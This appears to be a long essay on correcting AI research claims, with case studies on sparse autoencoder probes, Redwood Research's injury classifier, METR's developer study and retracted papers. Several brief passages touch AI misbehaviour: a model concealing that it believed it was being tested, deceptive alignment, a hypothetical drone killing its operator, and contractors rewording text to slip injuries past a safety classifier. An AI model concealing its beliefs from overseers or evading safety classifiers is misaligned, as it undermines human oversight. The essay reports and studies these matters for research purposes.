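Kantamneni and Engels put a notice at the top of their original post saying their results were "now substantially more negative", with a link to the paper. They listed the findings that had changed and reversed their old conclusion almost word for word, stating that SAE probes are not a useful addition to the toolkit. They retitled the post but quoted the old title, so anyone who remembered it could recognise what they were withdrawing. In a second post, they explained that promising results had "initially tricked" them and that the improvements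 disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline.

This correction is close to the kind that worked best in Kan and colleagues' experiments, because it names the failed claim and explains what produced the original observation. But the old text remains below the notice and still ends by recommending SAE probes, so a reader who arrives partway down the page could miss the correction.

The paper's claim is also suitably narrow. Kantamneni and colleagues call it "a single rigorously evaluated datapoint" and say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted the paper, so a thorough negative result can get past reviewers despite their bias against null results.

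These findings support one another, but readers could easily overestimate how independent they are. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both this paper and DeepMind's report, and Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote DeepMind's report, had worked on the study about removing dangerous knowledge. Both probing projects also relied mainly on the same family of SAEs, which DeepMind had released for its Gemma models. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model with different SAEs, and Apollo Research separately found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

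### Whether the experiment tested SAEs

In the discussion of DeepMind's report, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that its experiment had shown the limits of interpretability in that setting rather than of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with every concept clear and nothing missing, might not produce probes that cope better with unfamiliar data. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis that could be false however good SAEs are.

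If a perfect SAE would also have lost, the loss should hardly change anyone's opinion of SAEs. DeepMind's team had already partly conceded this, writing that in hindsight it was much less sure that even an ideal SAE should win. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's second post raised the same objection and added that an ideal SAE would still be extremely valuable for understanding how a model works.

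Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one of several reasons for the change of mind. If usefulness is the justification for SAEs, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been happy with a close second, but took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept or because the SAEs were poor. Nanda also agreed that the choice of tasks could have been much better.

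Marks accepted many of Nanda's other reasons but thought some of them should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. If a simple classifier does a job well, there is less need to understand the model's internal activity for that job, with SAEs or any other method.

Marks is right about the comparison between probes, but the objection doesn't apply to another of DeepMind's results, which is smaller than the headline result and better evidence about SAEs. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstruction of the activity. On the unfamiliar test, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activity, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAEs. The SAEs had therefore lost information that mattered for the task, which a perfect SAE would have kept.

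A team can prepare for this kind of objection by asking beforehand how a perfect version of its method would perform. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest testing SAE probes on models trained to play board games, where researchers know the true features. If probes built on the true features also lost to ordinary probes, the task would be unsuitable for showing an advantage from SAEs.

### What later work changed

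Results from the AxBench benchmark had also influenced DeepMind. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods steered a model's behaviour better than SAEs on this benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partially rebutted this finding. They chose features by matching them to tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, instead of relying on existing labels, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. SAEs then scored nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, although prompting still did better than either.

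So SAEs did poorly on AxBench partly because of how they were implemented, and the finding that prompting works better still stands. But the rebuttal is less favourable to SAEs than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 or so best matches between features and tags from each forum and took their LoRA score from the original benchmark. They showed that some SAE features steer well, not that SAEs can steer a model towards any concept a user chooses.

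Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality measure what people think they do. They first created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, so that they could count how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they rebuilt the activity fairly well. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

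When all the features were equally common, those three designs recovered almost none of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. A team that had tried only one of the three could have wrongly concluded that SAEs fail on even the simplest problem.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which they had restricted some parts to random values. They report that the restricted versions matched the fully trained ones on real models. For example, they scored 0.87 on feature interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which means changing one fact the model states without disturbing others.

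The "random" versions that did best were only partly random. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any concept, so training has plenty of room to adjust it. When the directions were completely fixed, the causal editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In one design, the share of the activity's variation that the SAE could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

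Completely fixed directions and trained ones both scored 0.70 on one measure, which required a single feature to identify a concept. A high score on that test is therefore poor evidence that training found anything real. The comparison weakens some of the earlier evidence for SAEs but does not show that they fail. Korznikov and colleagues similarly describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

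Researchers have also reported successes with SAEs. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that they could weaken a concept, without removing it entirely, more precisely with SAEs than with a model's own neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic's researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, see which features are active, and can use those features to monitor other transcripts. But they complain that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about irrelevant things like syntax.

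Anthropic's account describes how its researchers use SAEs but doesn't compare them with other tools, so it can't refute the negative results. It does fit DeepMind's prediction that SAEs would remain useful for exploring mysterious behaviour.

By late 2026, SAEs had serious competition even for that role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. The method helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Kantamneni, a leading critic of SAEs, worked on the paper with Marks, a leading critic of the case against them.

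Others question whether researchers need to train a separate tool. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable and that the classic evidence for superposition was misread. If so, much of the original reason for SAEs disappears. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

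Interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have also moved away from trying to decompose whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the DeepMind team's move towards solving immediate problems, and Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey's main reasons are that current safety work urgently needs interpretability and that models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down. The shift is therefore weak evidence that decomposition can't work.

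### Whether readers updated by the right amount

No one seems to have measured what researchers believed about SAEs before and after DeepMind's report, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso reports hearing from others that SAEs don't work, calls this an overcorrection, and identifies DeepMind's report as the apparent turning point.

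Even Garriga-Alonso, who is sympathetic, overstates what DeepMind's team decided when he writes that it stopped work on SAEs and moved to probes. The team said it would keep SAEs as a tool, and the new directions it listed were comparing models, studying deliberately deceptive ones and interpreting models that reason at length. Linear probes were the baseline that did best in the experiment. Garriga-Alonso seems to have confused the experiment's result with the team's decision, a mistake the report's title makes more likely.

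Researchers probably did not abandon SAEs altogether, however. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, which lists DeepMind's report among the critiques, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full-time on SAEs and related methods. Without an earlier figure, the estimate doesn't show whether that number had fallen.

The right update also depended on what a reader had hoped SAEs would do. Marks had always treated them as a rough tool and saw little reason to change course, but agreed that people who had expected a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's concepts probably had "a big update to make". Those people updated about correctly if they began using SAEs for exploration instead, but anyone who concluded that SAEs don't work went too far, because the experiments mostly compared SAEs with methods for finding concepts specified in advance. On this limited evidence, over-updating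 seems to have been the more common mistake in conversation, even though DeepMind's team had stated the limits of its claim unusually well.

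## Correcting a safety claim that is already in circulation

Kantamneni and Engels could put a notice on their old post about SAE probes, but they couldn't correct the slides, newsletters and conversations in which other people had already repeated its conclusion. By the time authors correct a claim, many of the people who believe it got it from somewhere else and may never see the correction, however well it is worded.

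### Where the correction appears

Adding a notice to the top of the original page and publishing a follow-up post takes a few minutes, and the two reach different readers. The notice reaches everyone who follows an old link or finds the page in a search, but misses people who read the page last year and have no reason to return. The post reaches the authors' current followers, but someone who lands on the old page won't see it unless that page links to it.

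Uploading a new version of a paper works well for new readers. But if the authors don't describe the change, someone who compares the versions can't tell whether a number changed because of a typo or because the finding no longer holds. A journal's retraction probably reaches the most people, because public databases list retractions and other services can use that data. But most AI safety research appears in blog posts, preprints and conference papers, which are rarely retracted this way.

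Deleting a paper is the worst option, because it leaves every copy of the claim in place and removes the one page where a notice could have gone. When MIT Sloan took down its paper attributing 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, the figure had already spread. Someone who follows a citation to a missing paper can't tell whether the paper was wrong or somebody moved the file. MIT Sloan could have posted a short note telling people not to use the 80% figure, and kept it up until the revised version was ready.

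The US Air Force's "rogue drone" story was corrected better. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran the Air Force's AI testing, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. The story spread worldwide within days. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference and published the account, added his correction to its page next to the original text.

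That correction names the false claim and replaces it with a true one, without disputing the underlying argument. Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible, and a system rewarded only for destroying targets could well treat its operator as an obstacle. But the scenario was a thought experiment, so anyone who had become more worried because they believed a real system had done this should have gone back to their earlier view.

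### Citations after retraction

Citations are the easiest way to measure whether a correction reaches people, and they fall after a retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with others from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before the retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. The ratio was 0.66 in the year after the retraction and 0.47 a year later. If the retracted papers would otherwise have kept their lead, retraction had reduced their citations by nearly two-thirds by that second year. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, put the loss at more than 80% after five years.

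Many retracted papers continue to be cited. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) drew a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 53% were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, while one paper received 637 of the 2,210 total.

Most citations of retracted papers don't seem to be criticisms. *Continued use of retracted papers* examined biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi quotes its finding that only 5.4% of the citing passages mentioned the retraction.

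A slow retraction may have hardly any effect. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes a study of 172 papers by one nutrition researcher, in which retractions and other warnings made little difference to citations. Journals took five years on average to publish these notices, and by then interest in the papers was at or near its peak. However, only 23 of the papers had been retracted, and an outside expert doubted that the result would apply to other authors' work.

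Well-known claims may be easier to correct than obscure ones. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that highly cited papers generally lost a larger share of their citations after retraction, and that their retractions attracted more attention online. This is mildly encouraging for safety claims that have spread widely.

*Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut citations by more than half, but notes that a failed replication seems to have a much weaker effect, if any. That is a less encouraging result for AI safety, because most corrections in the field look more like failed replications than retractions. They are new papers or posts that contradict an old one, which carries no official mark.

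### Work built on a retracted result

A correction also has to reach the work that relied on the claim. In medicine, the authors of treatment guidelines rely on meta-analyses of trials. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted trials and 847 reviews that had pooled at least one of them. They then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials:

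| What changed | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Sixty-eight reviews had conclusions that changed substantially, and 157 guideline documents had used evidence from them.

The change in significance is a poor measure of the damage, because removing even a sound trial from a meta-analysis leaves less data and can push a result across the significance threshold. A reversed direction is more worrying, though an effect close to zero can reverse easily. A smaller study, summarised by the French research centre CRESS, recalculated 166 meta-analyses from reviews in leading general medical journals. Of the new estimates, 96% stayed within the original confidence intervals, but in 14% of the reviews the findings in the abstract would have changed in a way that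 mattered to doctors.

Author carelessness can explain only some of the reviews that include retracted trials. In Xu and colleagues' data, 38% of the reviews were published after a journal had retracted one of the trials they included, so their authors could have known. The other 62% were published before the retraction and would have needed a later correction. Such corrections are rare, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

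A company's risk report can go out of date in the same way if it relies on a method that later fails. Authors who withdraw a safety finding should look up who has used it and write to the people whose conclusions depend on it. For most papers, there will be only a few such people.

### AI systems that repeat retracted papers

People increasingly learn about research from language models, whose training data may include the original claim many times and the correction once or never. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

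In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. The models had no internet access, but the retractions were old enough that they could have been in the training data. The models wrongly classified the paper as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases.

When given the full texts of papers that were still in good standing, the models made the opposite mistake and reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their answers. An answer that a paper has been retracted is therefore informative, although the reasons given for it are often wrong. The user learns almost nothing from an answer that a paper has not been retracted, because even the best of the three models gave that answer for 82% of the retracted papers and nearly all the sound ones, a likelihood ratio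 of about 0.82.

The explanation in the models' output was often that neither the title nor the abstract mentioned a retraction, which suggests putting the notice in the title. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to be retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED". When given the full texts, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine cases.

Products that can search the web have also made mistakes. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free tools about 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. The questions began with a general overview of the topic and ended with whether and why the paper had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering every question correctly for 8 of the papers. Three tools designed for research did not do so for any paper. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports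 that ChatGPT-4o, when asked about 93 retracted papers on stem cells, based 74 of its answers on retracted work. Current systems probably do better than all of these, but a search only helps if it finds the retraction notice.

Models can use a correction when it is clearly labelled. Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from EU laws, one as first published and one as officially corrected, and asked which applied. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and naming the law didn't help. When each passage came with its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the figure rose to 93%, and the four larger models were almost always right. The labels made the task easy, and the test didn't examine labels in training data. But authors can easily add a dated label next to the failed claim, and it helps human readers too.

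### A retraction without a reason

In May 2025 the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* published a meta-analysis of 51 studies on ChatGPT in education. It reported a "large positive impact" on learning, and many people on social media treated it as the first hard evidence that chatbots help students. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. According to Government Technology (2026), the notice cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without naming specific problems.

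Readers who wanted to know what was wrong had to look elsewhere. Landymore, in *A Major Paper Claiming AI Is Good for Students Just Got Retracted*, quotes the education researcher Ben Williamson, who thought the paper had combined poor studies that nobody could sensibly compare. Williamson also doubted that researchers could have produced dozens of good studies on ChatGPT so quickly. These criticisms are reasonable, but they are not the journal's reasons. The newsletter article *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn* nevertheless says the paper "was retracted because" of them, and assembles its explanation from phrases in Landymore's article.

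The difference affects what a reader should conclude. If the authors copied some numbers wrongly, a corrected analysis might still find a benefit. If the underlying studies were too poor to combine, no reanalysis would help, and similar papers would deserve less trust too. An audit described in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) gives separate evidence for that broader worry. It found serious flaws in research on AI in education, where all 39 meta-analyses had come out positive. But none of this shows that ChatGPT fails to help students.

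Landymore's article ends with its own correction, a note that the article now identifies the journal correctly. The note doesn't include the journal named before, so anyone who read the first version has to guess what the error was.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research tried to make an AI system that would almost never fail at a simple task. The system had to read three sentences of a story and write another in which nobody got hurt. A language model proposed sentences, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any that seemed to contain an injury. Injuries represented the catastrophes that a future AI system must never cause, even in rare or strange situations.

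The main method was adversarial training. People searched for descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, the team trained the classifier on those examples, and the search began again. In the most powerful attack, contractors reworded a sentence describing an injury until the classifier accepted it. Software showed them which words influenced the classifier's output and suggested replacements that would make it less likely to flag the sentence.

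Redwood's first post reported these results:

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries that got through on ordinary stories | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Time for a contractor with the software to find a failure | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The post acknowledged that the difference in the top row was within the margin of error. It described the bottom row as a significant improvement, and the whole project as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive alignment much less likely. (A deceptively aligned model behaves well while people are training or testing it and badly later.)

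A reader soon asked in the comments whether the method had worked. The reader had hoped it would make failures many times harder to find, perhaps impossible for someone working without help, but the time needed to find one had only doubled. One of the researchers called this an excellent question, wished the post had answered it, and admitted to having hoped for more.

Another reader questioned the claim that the software made finding failures about 1,000 times cheaper. That figure came from comparing contractors who were deliberately looking for failures with a random search through ordinary text. When the team compared contractors with and without the software, those who had it were only about twice as fast, although the researchers thought it would help more with finding the worst failures.

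The later results were worse. One of the researchers used the software to write, in about 40 minutes, a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave the passage a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. The classifier had not even learned the examples used to train it. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' rewrites as harmless, though most of the rewrites it had trained on contained injuries.

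The team then wrote in a second post that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. They had several ideas about what went wrong. The models were small, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the software. They had also told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which produced many borderline injuries and few graphic ones. They said that, for these reasons, they had not demonstrated a negative result either, and they still considered adversarial training promising.

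Redwood was right to withdraw its optimism about adversarial training without becoming pessimistic. The project was weak evidence that adversarial training is hard to get right, and even weaker evidence that it can't work.

The notice that Redwood added to its first post is less informative. It says that the tone was "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" and links to the second post. The notice is honest and prominent, and many authors would have added nothing. But it doesn't identify which of the post's claims to drop, so readers who don't follow the link have to work that out themselves, and the text below still presents the doubling as good news. A second notice further down, above a discussion of more theoretical questions, says that the researchers "no longer completely stand by" their claims there, but doesn't specify which ones.

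### METR's developer study

Redwood had described a weak result too favourably, whereas METR's study of software developers needed an update because its result was getting old. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it was speeding them up. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting.

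METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR warned that these numbers were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Others had several AI agents working at once, so nobody could say how long a single task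 had taken.

Withholding tasks from a study can greatly reduce the measured benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time on four of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI saves 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks AI helps with, the measured saving is 5 hours out of 70, or 7%. For this reason, METR thought its new estimates probably understated the benefit. From talking to developers, it believed AI was likely speeding them up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it said the data were "only very weak evidence" for how much.

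*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, reports that people soon began to share the update as new research showing an 18% productivity boost. This description omits the confidence interval, the result for new developers and METR's warning. The figure is also wrong, because a developer who needs 18% less time per task completes 22% more tasks per hour.

*AI coding tools and productivity* (2026) is more careful and reports that METR considered the results unreliable. But it describes only the 4% speedup as statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the 18% speedup has a wider interval that also includes zero.

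The same article calls the 18% a "sign-flip" from the original result. This is partly justified, because the gap between +19% and −18% is harder to attribute to chance than the −18% alone. A rough calculation that treats the two studies as independent gives a P value of about 0.02 for the gap. But the gap doesn't show how much of the change came from better tools, because the tasks, the pay and the mix of developers had also changed.

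*The AI Productivity Research Was Broken* (2026) makes a different error. It suggests that the selection problem in METR's second study undermines the past two years of research on AI and productivity. METR's update does not withdraw the 2025 result. The selection problem became serious in the later study because developers became much more reluctant to work without AI as the tools improved.

Even the blog post that objected to the 18% headline goes a little too far. It says developers won't work without AI any more and everyone uses it now, whereas METR thought selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* has a good summary. It gives both intervals, notes that both include a slowdown, and explains that the original finding remains valid for its setting but is weak evidence about developers today.

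Some of the confusion was avoidable. METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. The title of its February update announced a change to the experiment's design but gave no conclusion, so people supplied their own, as METR had warned in 2025 that they would. Other people missed the update. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) describes seeing the original result everywhere and coming across the update only much later, by chance.

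### Whether admitting an error costs authors

Authors who know how to correct a claim may still hesitate because they expect to look incompetent. The evidence, all of it from outside AI safety, suggests that this fear is exaggerated.

Lu and colleagues measured how a paper's retraction affects citations to its authors' earlier, unretracted papers. When someone else had reported the error, the earlier papers lost 6.9% of their annual citations on average, and 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors had reported it themselves, their earlier papers had no detectable loss. The retracted paper itself lost about the same share of its citations in both cases.

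Lu and colleagues' data don't establish that reporting one's own error removes the citation penalty. People who fabricate data rarely report themselves, so self-reported errors are probably more innocent on average, and readers may be responding to that, a possibility Lu and colleagues mention. It also fits an analysis cited in *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, in which a retraction reduced citations to an author's other work by 10%, or by 20% if it involved misconduct. Only about a fifth of the retractions in Lu and colleagues' data were self-reported, so a small penalty could have gone undetected. Authors who keep their citations could also still lose jobs or grants.

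Experiments can vary how a researcher responds to an error while holding the error constant. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, told 4,786 American adults about a researcher who had published an interesting result, and about what the researcher did next. If the researcher failed to repeat the result and published the failure, people's ratings of the researcher's ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations and their ratings of the researcher's ethics by 0.44. If the researcher dismissed the failure, both ratings fell by about 0.3. Both fell further if the researcher moved on to other questions without checking the result.

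Another 313 people, all active psychology researchers, gave broadly similar answers, although they were more forgiving of someone who moved on. They also thought a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring but certain results. Researchers may therefore admire quite different things from those they expect employers to reward. Participants also knew nothing else about the imaginary scientist, whereas real colleagues have rivalries and remember each other's past behavior.

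Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another team had failed to replicate a finding. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean a worse reputation, they gave 2.09 to another scientist who said "it looks like I was wrong" and 2.38 to one who still believed in the effect. Scientists who imagined that the finding was their own expected an average score of 2.87, which was harsher than the 2.24 they gave to others. The cases were imaginary, and the scientists may have been unusually sympathetic because they had volunteered through social media and mailing lists for a survey about replication.

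For readers, the benefit of an admission looks much larger. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, asked 96 people how likely an attractive finding was to be correct after other researchers had contradicted it:

| Where the contradictory report appeared | Original authors silent | Original authors accept it |
|---|---|---|
| A low-ranked online journal | 78.9% | 41.6% |
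| The same prestigious journal | 50.3% | 16.4% |

A second experiment, with 182 people and no mention of the journals' rank, found the same pattern. This response makes sense, because authors seldom give up a finding without good reason. But the experiments measured only belief in the finding, so they can't show whether the admission lowered readers' opinions of the authors. Each participant also rated every version, with the authors' admission always added last, which made its importance hard to miss.

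Redwood's readers seem to have reacted much as these studies would predict. One wrote that the second post made them hopeful about how researchers could discuss their mistakes, and another praised the team for not always framing its work positively. But readers who disapproved may not have left comments. Participants in these studies also weren't judging companies, which have to consider customers and regulators when they admit a safety failure.

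### What a correction notice should contain

A good notice tells readers what the authors claimed, what failed, what still stands and what to believe now. Redwood could have put all of this at the top of its first post:

> Correction: This post said that adversarial training had made our classifier significantly harder to fool. The training only doubled the time people using our software needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes, and we have since found graphic injuries that the classifier misses. The measurements below still stand, but the figure of 1,000 compares our software with random sampling. The software makes people about 2 times faster at finding failures. These results do not show that adversarial training can't work, because poor choices in training may explain them.

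This is longer than the real notice, but it takes less than half a minute to read, and readers who never open the second post will still end up with roughly the right belief.

A result that has gone out of date needs different wording, because a reader who sees the word "correction" may assume that the original was wrong. A notice on METR's 2025 study might read:

> Update, February 2026: In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval +2% to +39%). We stand by that result for those developers and those tools. AI probably speeds up such developers now, but we can't say by how much, because many of them withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

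If the authors don't yet know what went wrong, they should post a notice anyway, saying which claim is in doubt and when they expect to know more. Waiting for a complete explanation gives the claim more time to spread, and the nutrition papers suggest that a notice five years late may change very little.

The notice needs to be dated, and the original text should remain readable beneath it so that people can see what changed. If the title states the failed claim, it has to change too, as the title of Kantamneni and Engels's post did, because search results and language models often show only the title. The authors should also post the correction wherever they first promoted the claim. If a social media thread made the finding famous, a reply in that thread will reach people who would never open the paper.
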